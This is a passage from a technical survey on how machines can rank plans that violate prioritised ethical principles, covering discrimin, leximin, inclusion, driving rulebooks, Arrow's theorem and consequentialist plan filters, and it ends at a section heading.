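Best-out does not separate {h, k} from {k}, although {h, k} contains an extra violation. Discrimin ignores k, which both sets share, and ranks {h, k} as worse because it also contains h. Discrimin does not rank {k} against {h}, because each violates a goal that the other respects and the two goals have equal priority. Leximin ranks {k} and {h} as equal because each contains one violation at that priority.

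Discrimin preserves the strict preferences of best-out, and leximin preserves those of discrimin. If best-out ranks one plan above another, the worse plan has a violation graver than any in the better plan. The plans cannot share that violation, so discrimin ranks them the same way. If discrimin ranks one plan above another, the plans have the same violations above some level of gravity, and at that level the worse plan has all the violations of the better one and at least one more. Leximin therefore ranks them the same way too. Best-out and leximin rank every pair of plans, but discrimin generally does not.

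Discrimin differs from the plan order on Dennis's slides only when the gravest unshared violations are equally grave. It then leaves the plans unranked instead of comparing total numbers. The slides' order ranked plans A, B and C in a cycle. Discrimin avoids the cycle because it ranks C above A and leaves B unranked against both.

The choice between discrimin and leximin also affects how cautiously a program reasons. Benferhat and colleagues consider a program that has contradictory information. It keeps the best consistent parts and accepts a conclusion only if it follows from every one of them. Leximin usually counts fewer parts as best than discrimin does, so the program can accept more conclusions. In fault diagnosis, where each discarded statement stands for a faulty component, leximin with equal priorities selects the explanation with the fewest faults.

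Comparing two options is quick under discrimin and leximin, but finding the best one can be hard if the options are combinations of many choices. *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote* (Lang, 2003) gives the example of a dinner with four courses and six possibilities for each, which makes 1,296 menus. Each further course multiplies that number by six. One better menu is enough to show that a menu is not the best, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no better menu exists. An agent that receives three plans from its planner avoids this difficulty because it can compare them all.

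If every principle has a different rank, two plans' gravest remaining violations are never equally grave, so discrimin and leximin both order plans as strict priority does. If all ranks are equal, best-out only separates plans that violate something from plans that violate nothing, and discrimin becomes the inclusion rule.

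## Leaving some conflicts unranked

Under every policy described so far, designers must either rank one principle above another or treat violating them as equally bad. They cannot record that neither judgement is justified. Some philosophers and engineers think that a complete order therefore requires judgements that ethics does not support.

### Duties without a fixed order

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross lists several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. He calls these duties "prima facie", meaning that each counts for or against an action but a weightier duty can override it. According to Ross, a person may help accident victims even if it means breaking a trivial promise to meet a friend, but a serious promise may outweigh a small benefit to someone else. He thought that the duty not to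 harm usually outweighs the duty to help, but that no general rule settles how much each duty weighs in every case, so people have to judge each conflict when it arises.

Dennis and colleagues cite this book for deontological ethics, the family of theories based on duties. Their policy implements prima facie duties in one respect, because an overridden principle stays in force. They contrast this with "contrary-to-duty" obligations, which apply only once an agent has neglected another obligation. But they replace Ross's case-by-case judgement with ranks that designers fix in advance for each phase of flight. If helping ranks above promise-keeping, the machine breaks every promise that conflicts with helping, even serious ones, unless the designers add a separate principle for those.

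Other researchers start from cases. *MedEthEx*, which advises on medical dilemmas, and *EthEl*, which reminds patients to take their medication, use several prima facie duties. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), both systems learn when one action takes precedence over another. This approach is closer to Ross's, although the systems still apply the learned rule mechanically to new cases.

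Data on driving offer some support for Ross. *ScenicRules* compared its default order of rule groups with people's preferences between trajectories in 92 scenarios, and the two agreed about 81% of the time. Agreement rose to about 86% when the order could differ between scenarios. Some of this gain was inevitable, because the algorithm chose each order to fit the same preferences used to measure agreement. In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default order favours swerving to keep a distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem.

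Ross denied that duties have a general ranking, but he still expected careful judgement to settle each case. A stronger view is that some conflicts have no right answer even when all the facts are known. Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that many well-known dilemmas have no agreed answer. Designers who rank the principles anyway are therefore taking a side they may be unable to defend, although disagreement does not prove that no answer exists.

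### The inclusion rule

The inclusion rule does not favor one principle over another, because its only assumption is that an extra violation makes a plan worse. Two plans tie if they violate exactly the same principles, and they are unranked if each violates a principle that the other does not.

A policy with more principles can rank a smaller share of pairs of plans. Suppose there are n principles and plan A's violations are a subset of plan B's. For each principle, either both plans violate it, neither does, or only B does. This gives 3ⁿ combinations, and in 2ⁿ of them the plans violate the same principles. The rule therefore ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ of the 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1)/2 pairs of different violation sets. This share is 43% for the five principles in the low-fuel case, 19% for the eight properties in Drechsler and Plump's policy, and less than 1% for the 19 rules in *ScenicRules*. A real planner may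 return some combinations more often than others, so these shares are only a rough guide.

The inclusion rule also leaves easy conflicts unranked. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that must either kill a human or leave a door open. Neither violation set contains the other, so the rule does not favour leaving the door open. The counting rule ranks the two plans equally because each involves one violation.

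### Inclusion within levels

Grandi and colleagues solve this problem by arranging values in levels Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, with the most important values in Ω₁. They write each value as a formula in a temporal logic for plans of finite length, in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". For example, G¬dangerous means that the robot never does anything dangerous.

Let Satₖ(p) be the set of values at level k that plan p satisfies. Grandi and colleagues define two orders:

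- **Qualitative.** Plan p is better than plan q if, at some level k, Satₖ(q) is a proper subset of Satₖ(p), and the plans satisfy exactly the same values at every more important level.
- **Quantitative.** This is rank-by-rank counting, expressed in terms of values satisfied instead of principles violated.

The qualitative order is the same as discrimin. Suppose a, b and c are all at the top level, and one plan violates a while another violates b and c. The quantitative order ranks the first plan as better because it has fewer violations at that level, but the qualitative order leaves the two plans unranked, whatever they violate at lower levels.

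If the designers place the two values at different levels, both orders rank killing the human below leaving the door open. Grandi and colleagues also prove that any plan unbeaten under either order is unbeaten under plain inclusion, so levels narrow the choice without contradicting the inclusion rule.

The main example is a hospital robot that is delivering blood when somebody blocks its way. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its next is never to be annoying. Its two goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. A setting called the degree of morality determines where these goals rank relative to the values.

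| Situation | Order of importance | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, far from the theatre | Danger, annoyance, goals | Ask |
| Urgent delivery, far from the theatre | Danger, goals, annoyance | Horn |
| Urgent delivery, near the theatre | Danger, goals, annoyance | Ask |

In the urgent delivery far from the theatre, neither plan is dangerous, so the choice depends on the goals. Using the horn gets the blood there on time, whereas asking makes it late. Near the theatre, using the horn violates the value at the top level. Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting the setting so that the goals can never rank above the value against danger.

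The qualitative order ranks the plans in all three situations, because at the deciding level one plan always satisfies everything the other does and more. This could fail if the designers put annoyance and the goals at the same level. Far from the theatre, asking would then satisfy "never annoying" and "reach the destination", while using the horn would satisfy "reach the destination" and "without delay". The plans would tie in the quantitative order, since each satisfies two values, and the qualitative order would leave them unranked.

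### How hard it is to find the best plan

As in Lang's dinner example, comparing two options is quick. A program can simulate each plan, check every value against the result, and apply the qualitative order, all in polynomial time. Grandi and colleagues prove that three related problems are PSPACE-complete:

- deciding whether the values conflict, so that no plan satisfies them all;
- deciding whether a given set of values can be satisfied together but could not be enlarged;
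- deciding whether a better plan exists within a given number of steps.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves them quickly in general. The proofs show that the ethical problems include ordinary planning with a single goal as a special case. That planning is already PSPACE-complete, so the difficulty does not come from the ordering of values. An agent that chooses from a planner's short list therefore cannot be sure that the list contains the best plans.

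### Rulebooks for automated driving

Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that plans satisfy by degree. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks, which allow for degrees, for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives a trajectory a number for how badly it violates the rule, such as the time the car spends above the speed limit. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order that may leave some of them unranked relative to each other.

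Censi and colleagues compare trajectories using the method that Andréka and colleagues studied. A trajectory that violates a rule more than its rival does counts as at least as good only if it violates some higher-priority rule less.

In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
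|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Avoiding a blockage has the highest priority and a short path has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectory a ranks below all the others, and c ranks above d because it is shorter, but b is unranked against both c and d. If the developers rank lane keeping above clearance, the car chooses b. With the opposite ranking, it chooses c.

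Censi and colleagues also allow rules to have equal rank, but they treat equal rank differently from Ethan. They compare these rules one by one, so a violation of one does not cancel out a violation of another. Trajectories tie only if they have the same score on every rule. Developers who want to trade equally ranked rules against each other must first combine them, for example in a weighted sum.

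Censi and colleagues leave gaps in the ranking partly for political reasons. They argue that public debate and regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, and that manufacturers can decide the rest. A gap may therefore mean only that someone else will make the decision. In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

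### What happens to the gaps in practice

nuTonomy's developers filled in the missing priorities before the car planned its route. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, does the same, relying on a proof that any rulebook can be extended to a complete order without reversing any of its preferences. The best plan under the complete order is also unbeaten under the original rulebook.

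This guarantees a defensible plan, but the choice of order still matters, and a strict order can rule out reasonable compromises. Suppose a car would pass 60 cm too close to an obstacle if it stayed in its lane, and each centimetre it moves over the lane boundary adds a centimetre of clearance. If neither rule has priority, no option is better than moving over by 30 cm. Under a strict order, the car moves over by the full 60 cm if clearance comes first and stays in its lane if lane keeping does.

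Other researchers replace the order with numerical penalties. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The researchers sort nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and give the higher tiers much larger penalties. In 150 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner typically took 28 milliseconds to plan. The researchers state that the penalties do not preserve strict priority, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one.

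Their method also settles conflicts within a tier. At each moment, the rules in a tier share one penalty that depends only on the largest violation. For example, collision avoidance and the road boundary are both in the safety tier. If the planned distance from another vehicle is too short, the plan can also violate the road-boundary constraint at that moment, by up to the same numerical amount as the shortfall, without further penalty.

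*ScenicRules* tests driving software using a single "error value", which is the total weight of the violated rules. A rule with m rules below it in the rulebook has weight 2ᵐ. This preserves all the rulebook's priorities, but it also compares rules that the rulebook leaves unranked. If one such rule has three rules below it and another has none, their weights are 8 and 1. Adding a comfort rule below the first would double the first rule's weight to 16, although nobody has judged that rule more important than the other.

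Some recent work leaves some objectives unranked. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) trains driving software with partly ordered objectives, instead of adding them up or putting them in a strict order. In *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026) search a network for all the routes that no other route beats. The number of these routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. They tested their algorithm on a road map with more than 320,000 locations, using one top rule and three lower rules that were not ranked against each other. An older method solved none of the test problems within five minutes, while theirs solved all but the three largest.

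Their algorithm can also save time by returning an approximate set of routes, but the guarantee for this set is weak. Suppose rule 1 has priority over rule 2, one route scores 1 on both, and another scores 1 on rule 1 and 1,000 on rule 2. The first route is clearly better, but with a tolerance of 1%, the definition allows the second to replace it because their scores on rule 1 are close enough. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues acknowledge that the routes in an approximate set need not be close to optimal.

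### Gaps from overlapping contexts

Gaps can also arise by accident. In Dennis and colleagues' example, two phases of flight overlap, and neither policy relates φ₂ to φ₃. Both policies give φ₁ rank 1, and each gives its other principle rank 2, so violating φ₂ or φ₃ is worse than violating φ₁.

A rank only has meaning within its own list, so sharing the number 2 does not make φ₂ and φ₃ equally important. For example, "do not collide with people" has rank 3 in the brake failure but rank 5 in the low-fuel case, where rank 3 belongs to "do not collide with objects on ground". A program that merged the two lists by number could treat hitting a person as no worse than hitting an object.

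Dennis and colleagues conclude that an agent in overlapping contexts would need a different way to select plans. Two policies might also contradict each other, with one ranking φ₂ above φ₃ and the other doing the reverse. These gaps and contradictions, unlike the conflicts that may have no right answer, come from incomplete design work. The designers could remove them by writing a policy for the combined context.

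### When the machine still has to act

The obvious objection to leaving plans unranked is that a machine such as the low-fuel aircraft must still act. There are three main replies.

**Asking a person** suits Ross's view, because a person can judge the particular case. Drechsler and Plump suggest it for ties. A hospital robot stuck in a corridor would usually have time to ask, but a car often would not. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second and move towards it at 1 metre per second. If the car did not brake, it would collide with them in just over a second.

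The machine could use a secondary goal, such as saving fuel, to choose among unranked plans, but it has to discard any plan beaten by inclusion first. Suppose plan A violates {a} and uses 30 litres of fuel, plan B violates {a, b} and uses 10, and plan C violates {c} and uses 20. By inclusion, A beats B, and C is unranked against both. If the machine compares plans in pairs and decides the unranked pairs by fuel use, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If it discards B first and then compares fuel use, it selects C. This avoids the cycle, but if A were unavailable, the machine would select B instead of C, so the availability of a plan it doesn't follow can still affect its choice.

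**Any unbeaten plan is acceptable.** *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines a trajectory as optimal if, whenever an alternative is less risky under one rule, the trajectory is less risky than that alternative under another rule that is not lower in priority. The machine can therefore always give a reason for its choice.

The reason may be poor, however. In the low-fuel case, landing on the road and landing in the field with people are both unbeaten under the inclusion rule. Landing among people spares critical infrastructure, but few would accept that as a justification. Accepting any unbeaten plan is reasonable only if the designers have already ranked the conflicts where one violation is clearly worse.

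A machine that keeps replanning can also end up with a worse plan than it started with. If plan A ranks above plan B, and plan C is unranked against both, the machine could switch from A to C and later from C to B without ever choosing a plan that ranks below its current one. To prevent this, the program has to remember the plans it gave up and check whether they are still available.

### Telling a tie from a gap

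Neither plan is better in a tie or a gap, but slightly improving one plan can distinguish the two cases. If A and B tie and A⁺ is slightly better than A, then A⁺ must also be better than B, by transitivity. So if A⁺ is not better than B, A and B were not tied. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to identify options that cannot be ranked by value.

In the hospital robot example, with annoyance and the goals at the same level, asking and sounding the horn tie under the quantitative order and are unranked under the qualitative order. Suppose the designers add "save battery power" at a lower level, and a version of the horn plan satisfies it while asking does not. The quantitative order now ranks the horn plan higher, because the small saving breaks the tie. The qualitative order still leaves the plans unranked, because their conflict at the higher level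 remains. Similarly, making trajectory c slightly shorter in the obstacle example would not rank it above b.

Designers can use the same test before they give two principles the same rank. In the intruder case, the turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule share rank 2. The designers could imagine two plans, one breaking each rule, and then suppose that one plan also scratches the aircraft. A shared rank is appropriate if the scratch would lead them to choose the other plan, but not if they would still be unable to choose.

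Designers may be unable to choose between two violations because the two cannot be ranked, or because one is much worse and they do not know which. The test does not distinguish between these cases. More evidence or discussion could resolve the uncertainty in the second case, but would not help in the first.

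## The properties of the rules compared

The table compares six rules by seven properties. Leximin on graded values gives each plan a value for every principle on a common scale, for example from 0 for full respect down to −5 for the worst violation. The other five rules treat each principle as either violated or not.

| Property | Counting | Worst violation | Inclusion | Strict priority | Rank-by-rank counting | Leximin on graded values |
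|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An extra violation always makes a plan worse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymity among principles | Yes | Only within a rank | Yes | No | Only within a rank | Yes |
| Independence of shared violations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No number of lesser violations outweighs a graver one | No | Yes | Leaves the plans unranked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
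| Comparisons between principles | All equal | An order with ties | None | An order without ties | An order with ties | Every grade of every principle on one scale |

Independence of shared violations means that adding the same violation to two plans never changes how they compare. The property about lesser violations requires a rule to rank a plan with one grave violation below a plan with any number of lesser ones.

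### Proofs and counterexamples

The argument that rank-by-rank counting is complete and transitive also applies to the four other complete rules, because each describes a plan by a number or a fixed-length list of numbers. The counting rule uses the number of violations, and the worst-violation rule uses the highest rank violated. Strict priority uses a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per principle in order of importance, and leximin uses the sorted values. Comparing such lists entry by entry cannot produce a cycle. The plan order on Dennis's slides could produce a cycle because it discards shared violations separately for each pair of plans, so no fixed list describes a plan.

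The inclusion rule is transitive because a subset of a subset is itself a subset. It is not complete because, in the low-fuel case, the road {4,2} and the field with people {5,2} each involve a violation that the other avoids.

An extra violation makes a plan worse under every rule except the worst-violation rule, which ties the power lines with the road. Under both counting rules, it raises the total count and the count at its own rank without changing the other counts. Under strict priority, it decides the comparison because it is the only difference between the two plans. Under leximin, it lowers one value and leaves the others the same.

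A violation that two plans share adds the same amount to both counts, and it can never be the first difference under strict priority. Under leximin, it adds the same value to both lists. The worst-violation rule fails here too, because it ranks {2} above {3} but ties {5,2} with {5,3}. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2014) gives an everyday example in which Luka is choosing between two very expensive gyms, one of which is also inconveniently located. A rule that considers only the strongest argument ties the gyms because of their price, although the price gives Luka no reason to prefer either.

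The counting and inclusion rules are anonymous because neither uses information about which principle is which. The two rules that use ranks with ties treat principles alike only if they share a rank. Leximin is anonymous only between values, because the designer has already decided which values each principle can have. Its entry therefore differs from that of rank-by-rank counting.

In the brake failure example, the counting rule ranks {4} as better than {1,2}, so lesser violations can outweigh a graver one. The inclusion rule ranks neither set as better than the other.

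The last row shows what designers have to supply. For five principles, strict priority requires them to rank five items. If each principle has four grades of violation, leximin requires them to rank 20, which means someone has to judge, for example, whether slight damage to a power line is worse than serious damage to the aircraft.

### Repairing the worst-violation rule

The worst-violation rule fails two properties that most designers would want. Dubois and colleagues prove that there is only one way to repair it without giving up others. Their theorem covers arguments for and against an option, but it also applies when there are only arguments against. Suppose that a ranking of plans

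- is complete and transitive,
- satisfies independence of shared violations,
- agrees with the worst-violation rule wherever that rule ranks one plan above another, and
- ties two single violations that have the same rank.

The ranking must then be rank-by-rank counting. Take any two plans, A and B. If A violates a principle that B respects, and B violates another of the same rank that A respects, replace A's violation with B's. The two violations tie on their own, so by independence the new version of A ties with the old one. Repeat this until no such pair remains, then remove every violation the plans share, which independence also permits. At each rank, at most one plan now has any violations left. If no violations remain, the plans tie. Otherwise, the plan with the gravest remaining violation is worse by the worst-violation rule. That plan is the one that had more violations at the highest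 rank where the original counts differed.

A designer might accept that gravity matters but object to counting violations. On this view, if violating a is as bad as violating b, and as bad as violating c, it is also as bad as violating both. Dubois and colleagues show that this condition generally conflicts with the others when principles share a rank. If {a} ties with {b, c} and with {b}, then by transitivity {b} ties with {b, c}, so violating c as well makes no difference.

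Treating discrimin's unranked plans as ties makes the ranking complete and keeps strict preferences transitive, but the ties are not transitive. For example, {b} ties with {a} and {a} ties with {b, c}, yet {b} ranks above {b, c}. Dubois and colleagues think counting is legitimate here because the number of arguments at each level is an ordinary number, even if the strength of an argument is only a position in an order.

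If no two principles share a rank, the repaired rule becomes strict priority. Psychologists call this procedure "Take the Best" and have studied it as a shortcut that people may use to compare two objects. Dubois and colleagues report that it was reasonably accurate in simulations and experiments, compared with rules that use more information.

### Arrow's theorem with principles as voters

Arrow's theorem identifies a set of properties that no rule can combine. It concerns rules that turn several rankings into one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how much it matters for criteria depends partly on whether rankings are the right kind of input. With principles as voters, the theorem has five conditions:

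- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering.** The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every principle ranks plan A above plan B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How two plans compare depends only on how the principles rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single principle always gets its way when it prefers one plan to another.

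If there are at least two principles and three plans, no rule satisfies all five.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show the difficulty with real criteria. They treat the metrics of an AI benchmark as voters that rank language models. On a set of questions about formal logic, three metrics rank three models as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
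| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Length of output, in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |
| Time, in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |

Two of the three metrics rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. A majority vote on each pair therefore produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

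The same pattern helps explain why the theorem holds. A group of criteria is decisive if the overall ranking places one option above another whenever every criterion in the group does. Weak Pareto makes the full set of criteria decisive. The proof splits a decisive group in two, shows that one part must be decisive, and repeats this until only one criterion is left.

Suppose that accuracy and length form a decisive group. Both rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, so the overall ranking does too. There are then two possibilities for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5:

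- GPT-4 ranks higher. Only accuracy favours this, so accuracy has prevailed against both other metrics.
- GPT-3.5 ranks at least as high. By transitivity it also ranks above Qwen1.5. Only length favours this, so length has prevailed against both other metrics.

The remaining conditions extend this one victory to every pair of options, which makes the winning metric a dictator.

The argument needs criteria that can rank three options at three different levels. Yes-or-no principles cannot do this, because each one divides the plans into at most two groups, so the theorem does not apply to violation sets. It applies to graded violations, such as the distances that Bremner and colleagues' governor measures, if the grades can occur in any combination. Three grades are enough, since each principle can then rank any three plans in any order.

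### Two grades and approval voting

In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If the principles are the voters and each approves the plans that respect it, the plan with the most approvals has the fewest violations, so approval voting is the same as the counting rule.

Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, show that approval voting satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions when every voter has only two grades. They also prove that it is the only rule that produces a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity and Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference makes two plans tie if every principle is indifferent between them. It excludes, for example, a rule that gives a default plan such as "stay on course"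 a head start.

Weak Pareto rarely applies directly to violation sets, but together with the other conditions it implies that an extra violation always makes a plan worse. Suppose that an extra violation of one principle did not make a plan worse. By anonymity, the same would be true of every principle. Adding violations one at a time to a plan with none would then never make it worse, so by transitivity a plan that violates every principle would be at least as good as one that violates none, which contradicts weak Pareto.

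Arrow's independence condition also prevents violations shared by two plans from affecting how a rule ranks them. A yes-or-no principle is indifferent between two plans whether both violate it or both respect it, and the condition requires a rule to treat these cases alike. The worst-violation rule breaks this condition because it ranks {2} and {3} differently but ties {5,2} with {5,3}.

Rank-by-rank counting satisfies Arrow's condition, because a shared violation never changes the difference between two counts. Whether it has a dictator depends on how many principles share the highest rank. In the low-fuel case, "do not collide with people" is the only principle at that rank, so it is a dictator and decides every comparison in which it favours one plan. If two principles shared the highest rank, they could cancel each other out, and neither would be a dictator. With yes-or-no violations,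 a designer can therefore rank principles by seriousness and still satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

This freedom disappears if the overall verdict can also have only two grades, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", with all plans in the same grade tied. Maniquet and Mongin prove that weak Pareto and Arrow's independence then lead to a dictator. Suppose a rule puts the plans with the fewest violations in the upper grade and the rest in the lower one:

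| Plan | Violations at first | Grade | Violations after z improves | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | {b} | Upper | {b} | Lower |
| y | {a, b} | Lower | {a, b} | Lower |
| z | {a} | Upper | None | Upper |

Plan x first ranks above plan y and then ties with it, although neither plan has changed. A full ranking by number of violations would keep x above y throughout.

### The price of graded violations

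When violations are graded, no rule can satisfy all the properties. Strict priority fails non-dictatorship, and the inclusion rule, applied to grades, fails completeness.

A designer could restore completeness by treating unranked plans as tied, but every principle would then have a veto. If one principle favoured plan A over plan B, B could not rank higher, however strongly the other principles favoured it. Such vetoes are hard to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Allan Gibbard proved a theorem in 1969 about rules that only have to make strict preferences transitive. If such a rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions apart from non-dictatorship, it gives vetoes to the members of some group of voters, which may contain only one voter.

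Another option is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, for example by ranking plans by their average position across the principles. Gordienko and colleagues show that such rankings can be unstable. They ranked 15 language models on history questions by their average position for accuracy, time and length, and Claude-3-Opus came third, ahead of GPT-3.5 in fifth place. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude-3-Opus, moved Claude-3-Opus down to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. If a machine ranked plans this way, an extra poor proposal from the planner could change which good plan the machine follows.

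Leximin avoids these problems by using more information than Arrow allows. Suppose plan x has the value −1 for lane keeping and −3 for clearance from an obstacle, and plan y has −2 for both. Leximin ranks y higher because its worst value is better. If y's value for lane keeping falls to −4, leximin ranks x higher. In both cases x is better for lane keeping and y is better for clearance, so a rule that used only the principles' rankings would have to rank the plans the same way each time. Leximin can distinguish the cases, but only if −3 for clearance really is worse than −2 for lane keeping and better than −4 for lane keeping.

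Designers may also be able to restrict the combinations of rankings. Suppose a car can move sideways by different distances, and each principle ranks one distance highest and the others lower the further they are from it. One principle might rank staying in the lane highest, another the greatest distance from a parked car, and a third the midpoint between the parked car and the oncoming traffic. Social choice theorists call such rankings single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved that a majority vote on each pair then produces a transitive ranking if the number of voters is odd. In this example, the midpoint would win. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and found that 1,426 had this structure in every subject.

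Not every restriction on preferences allows an anonymous rule of Arrow's kind. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), which deals with preferences over lotteries, two-grade preferences are the largest set that allows one, among sets that are varied enough in certain respects. A designer who adds a third grade therefore cannot expect to keep anonymity without some special structure like the one in the driving example.

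### Principles that can reject every plan

A machine can also use ethical principles to approve or reject plans, without ranking them. In 2024, Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, studied five principles of this kind. They wrote them in the situation calculus, a logical language that describes how each action changes the facts. Each principle takes a set of plans and returns the ones it permits:

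- **Utilitarianism** permits the plans with the best outcome.
- **Hedonism** permits every plan that leaves things better than they were at the start.
- **No New Harm** permits a plan if it introduces no avoidable harm.
- **Remove Harm** permits a plan if it removes every existing harm that some plan would remove.
- **Harm Avoidance** permits a plan if it leaves no avoidable harm, whether new or old.

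A harm is unavoidable, and does not count against a plan, if it is present after every available plan.

Limarga and colleagues tested these principles against eight ethical properties of their own and seven properties from the theory of choice. The first eight rows of the table show the ethical properties.

| Property | Requirement | Principles that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | Plans that end in the same state get the same verdict | All five |
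| Maximal Welfare | No available plan has a better outcome than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | If a plan is permitted, so is any plan with an outcome at least as good | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Independence | The verdict on a plan does not depend on the alternatives | Hedonism |
| Beneficence | Every permitted plan improves on the initial situation | Hedonism |
| Positive Responsibility | Plans that bring about the same new facts get the same verdict | No New Harm |
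| Negative Responsibility | Plans that preserve the same old facts get the same verdict | Remove Harm |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permitted, so is any plan that leaves only some or all of the same harms | The three harm-based principles |
| Consistency Preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permitted | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permitted plans changes nothing | All five |
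| Cut | Permitted plans stay permitted when rejected ones disappear | All five |
| Aizerman | Rejected plans stay rejected when other rejected ones disappear | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Chernoff | Permitted plans stay permitted when any others disappear | All five |
| Sen | If two sets have a permitted plan in common, any plan permitted in their overlap is permitted in both | All five |
| Arrow | If a smaller set keeps a permitted plan, the permitted plans in it are exactly those permitted before | All five |

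Consistency Preservation is the most important property for a machine that has to act, but four of the five principles do not satisfy it. In the main example, a fire breaks out on the top floor of an office building. A robot can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees, or raise the alarm and call the fire department, and it can combine these actions in different orders. Employees are injured unless the robot evacuates them first, and the building is damaged unless the robot extinguishes the fire first.

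If injury and damage both count as harms, No New Harm permits the five plans that begin with evacuation, and Remove Harm permits the five that begin with extinguishing the fire. Harm Avoidance permits no plan, because it requires a plan to satisfy both principles and each harm can be avoided only by allowing the other. Hedonism also permits no plan, because none leaves the situation better than at the start.

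The inclusion rule explains this result. A plan passes Harm Avoidance exactly when its set of harms is a subset of every other plan's set, so it must be at least as good as every alternative by inclusion. When two plans avoid different harms, there can be no plan that passes. The other two harm-based principles apply the same test, one to new harms only and the other to old harms only. In the low-fuel case, the only violation common to all three landing sites is that of the 500-foot rule. Harm Avoidance would permit only a landing that violated no other rule, so it would reject all three.

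A complete and transitive order over a finite list of plans cannot fail in this way. A program can go through the list and keep the better plan at each step, or either one if they tie. By transitivity, the last plan it keeps is at least as good as every plan on the list. Limarga and colleagues show that Utilitarianism satisfies all seven choice-theoretic properties, and so does choosing the best plans under any of the five complete rules in the first table.

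Harm Avoidance fails Aizerman for the same reason. If the robot could no longer begin by extinguishing the fire, damage to the building would be unavoidable and would not count. Harm Avoidance would then permit the plans that begin with evacuation, which it had rejected before. The deadlock would be resolved by removing only options that the principle already rejects.

Permitting every unbeaten plan avoids the deadlock, since a finite list always contains one. This rule satisfies Aizerman but fails Sen and Arrow. Suppose plans A, B and C violate {a}, {a, b} and {c} respectively. A beats B, so only A and C are permitted. If A becomes unavailable, B is permitted too, although C was permitted before and is still available. A designer who uses inclusion must therefore accept either that the machine may find no acceptable plan or that a rejected plan may become acceptable when a better one becomes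 unavailable.

Limarga and colleagues also try a hierarchical version of Utilitarianism that gives safety strict priority. It selects the safest plans and then, among those, the ones that least damage the building. It permits only plans in which the robot evacuates the employees and then immediately extinguishes the fire.

### Which properties an ethical ranking should have

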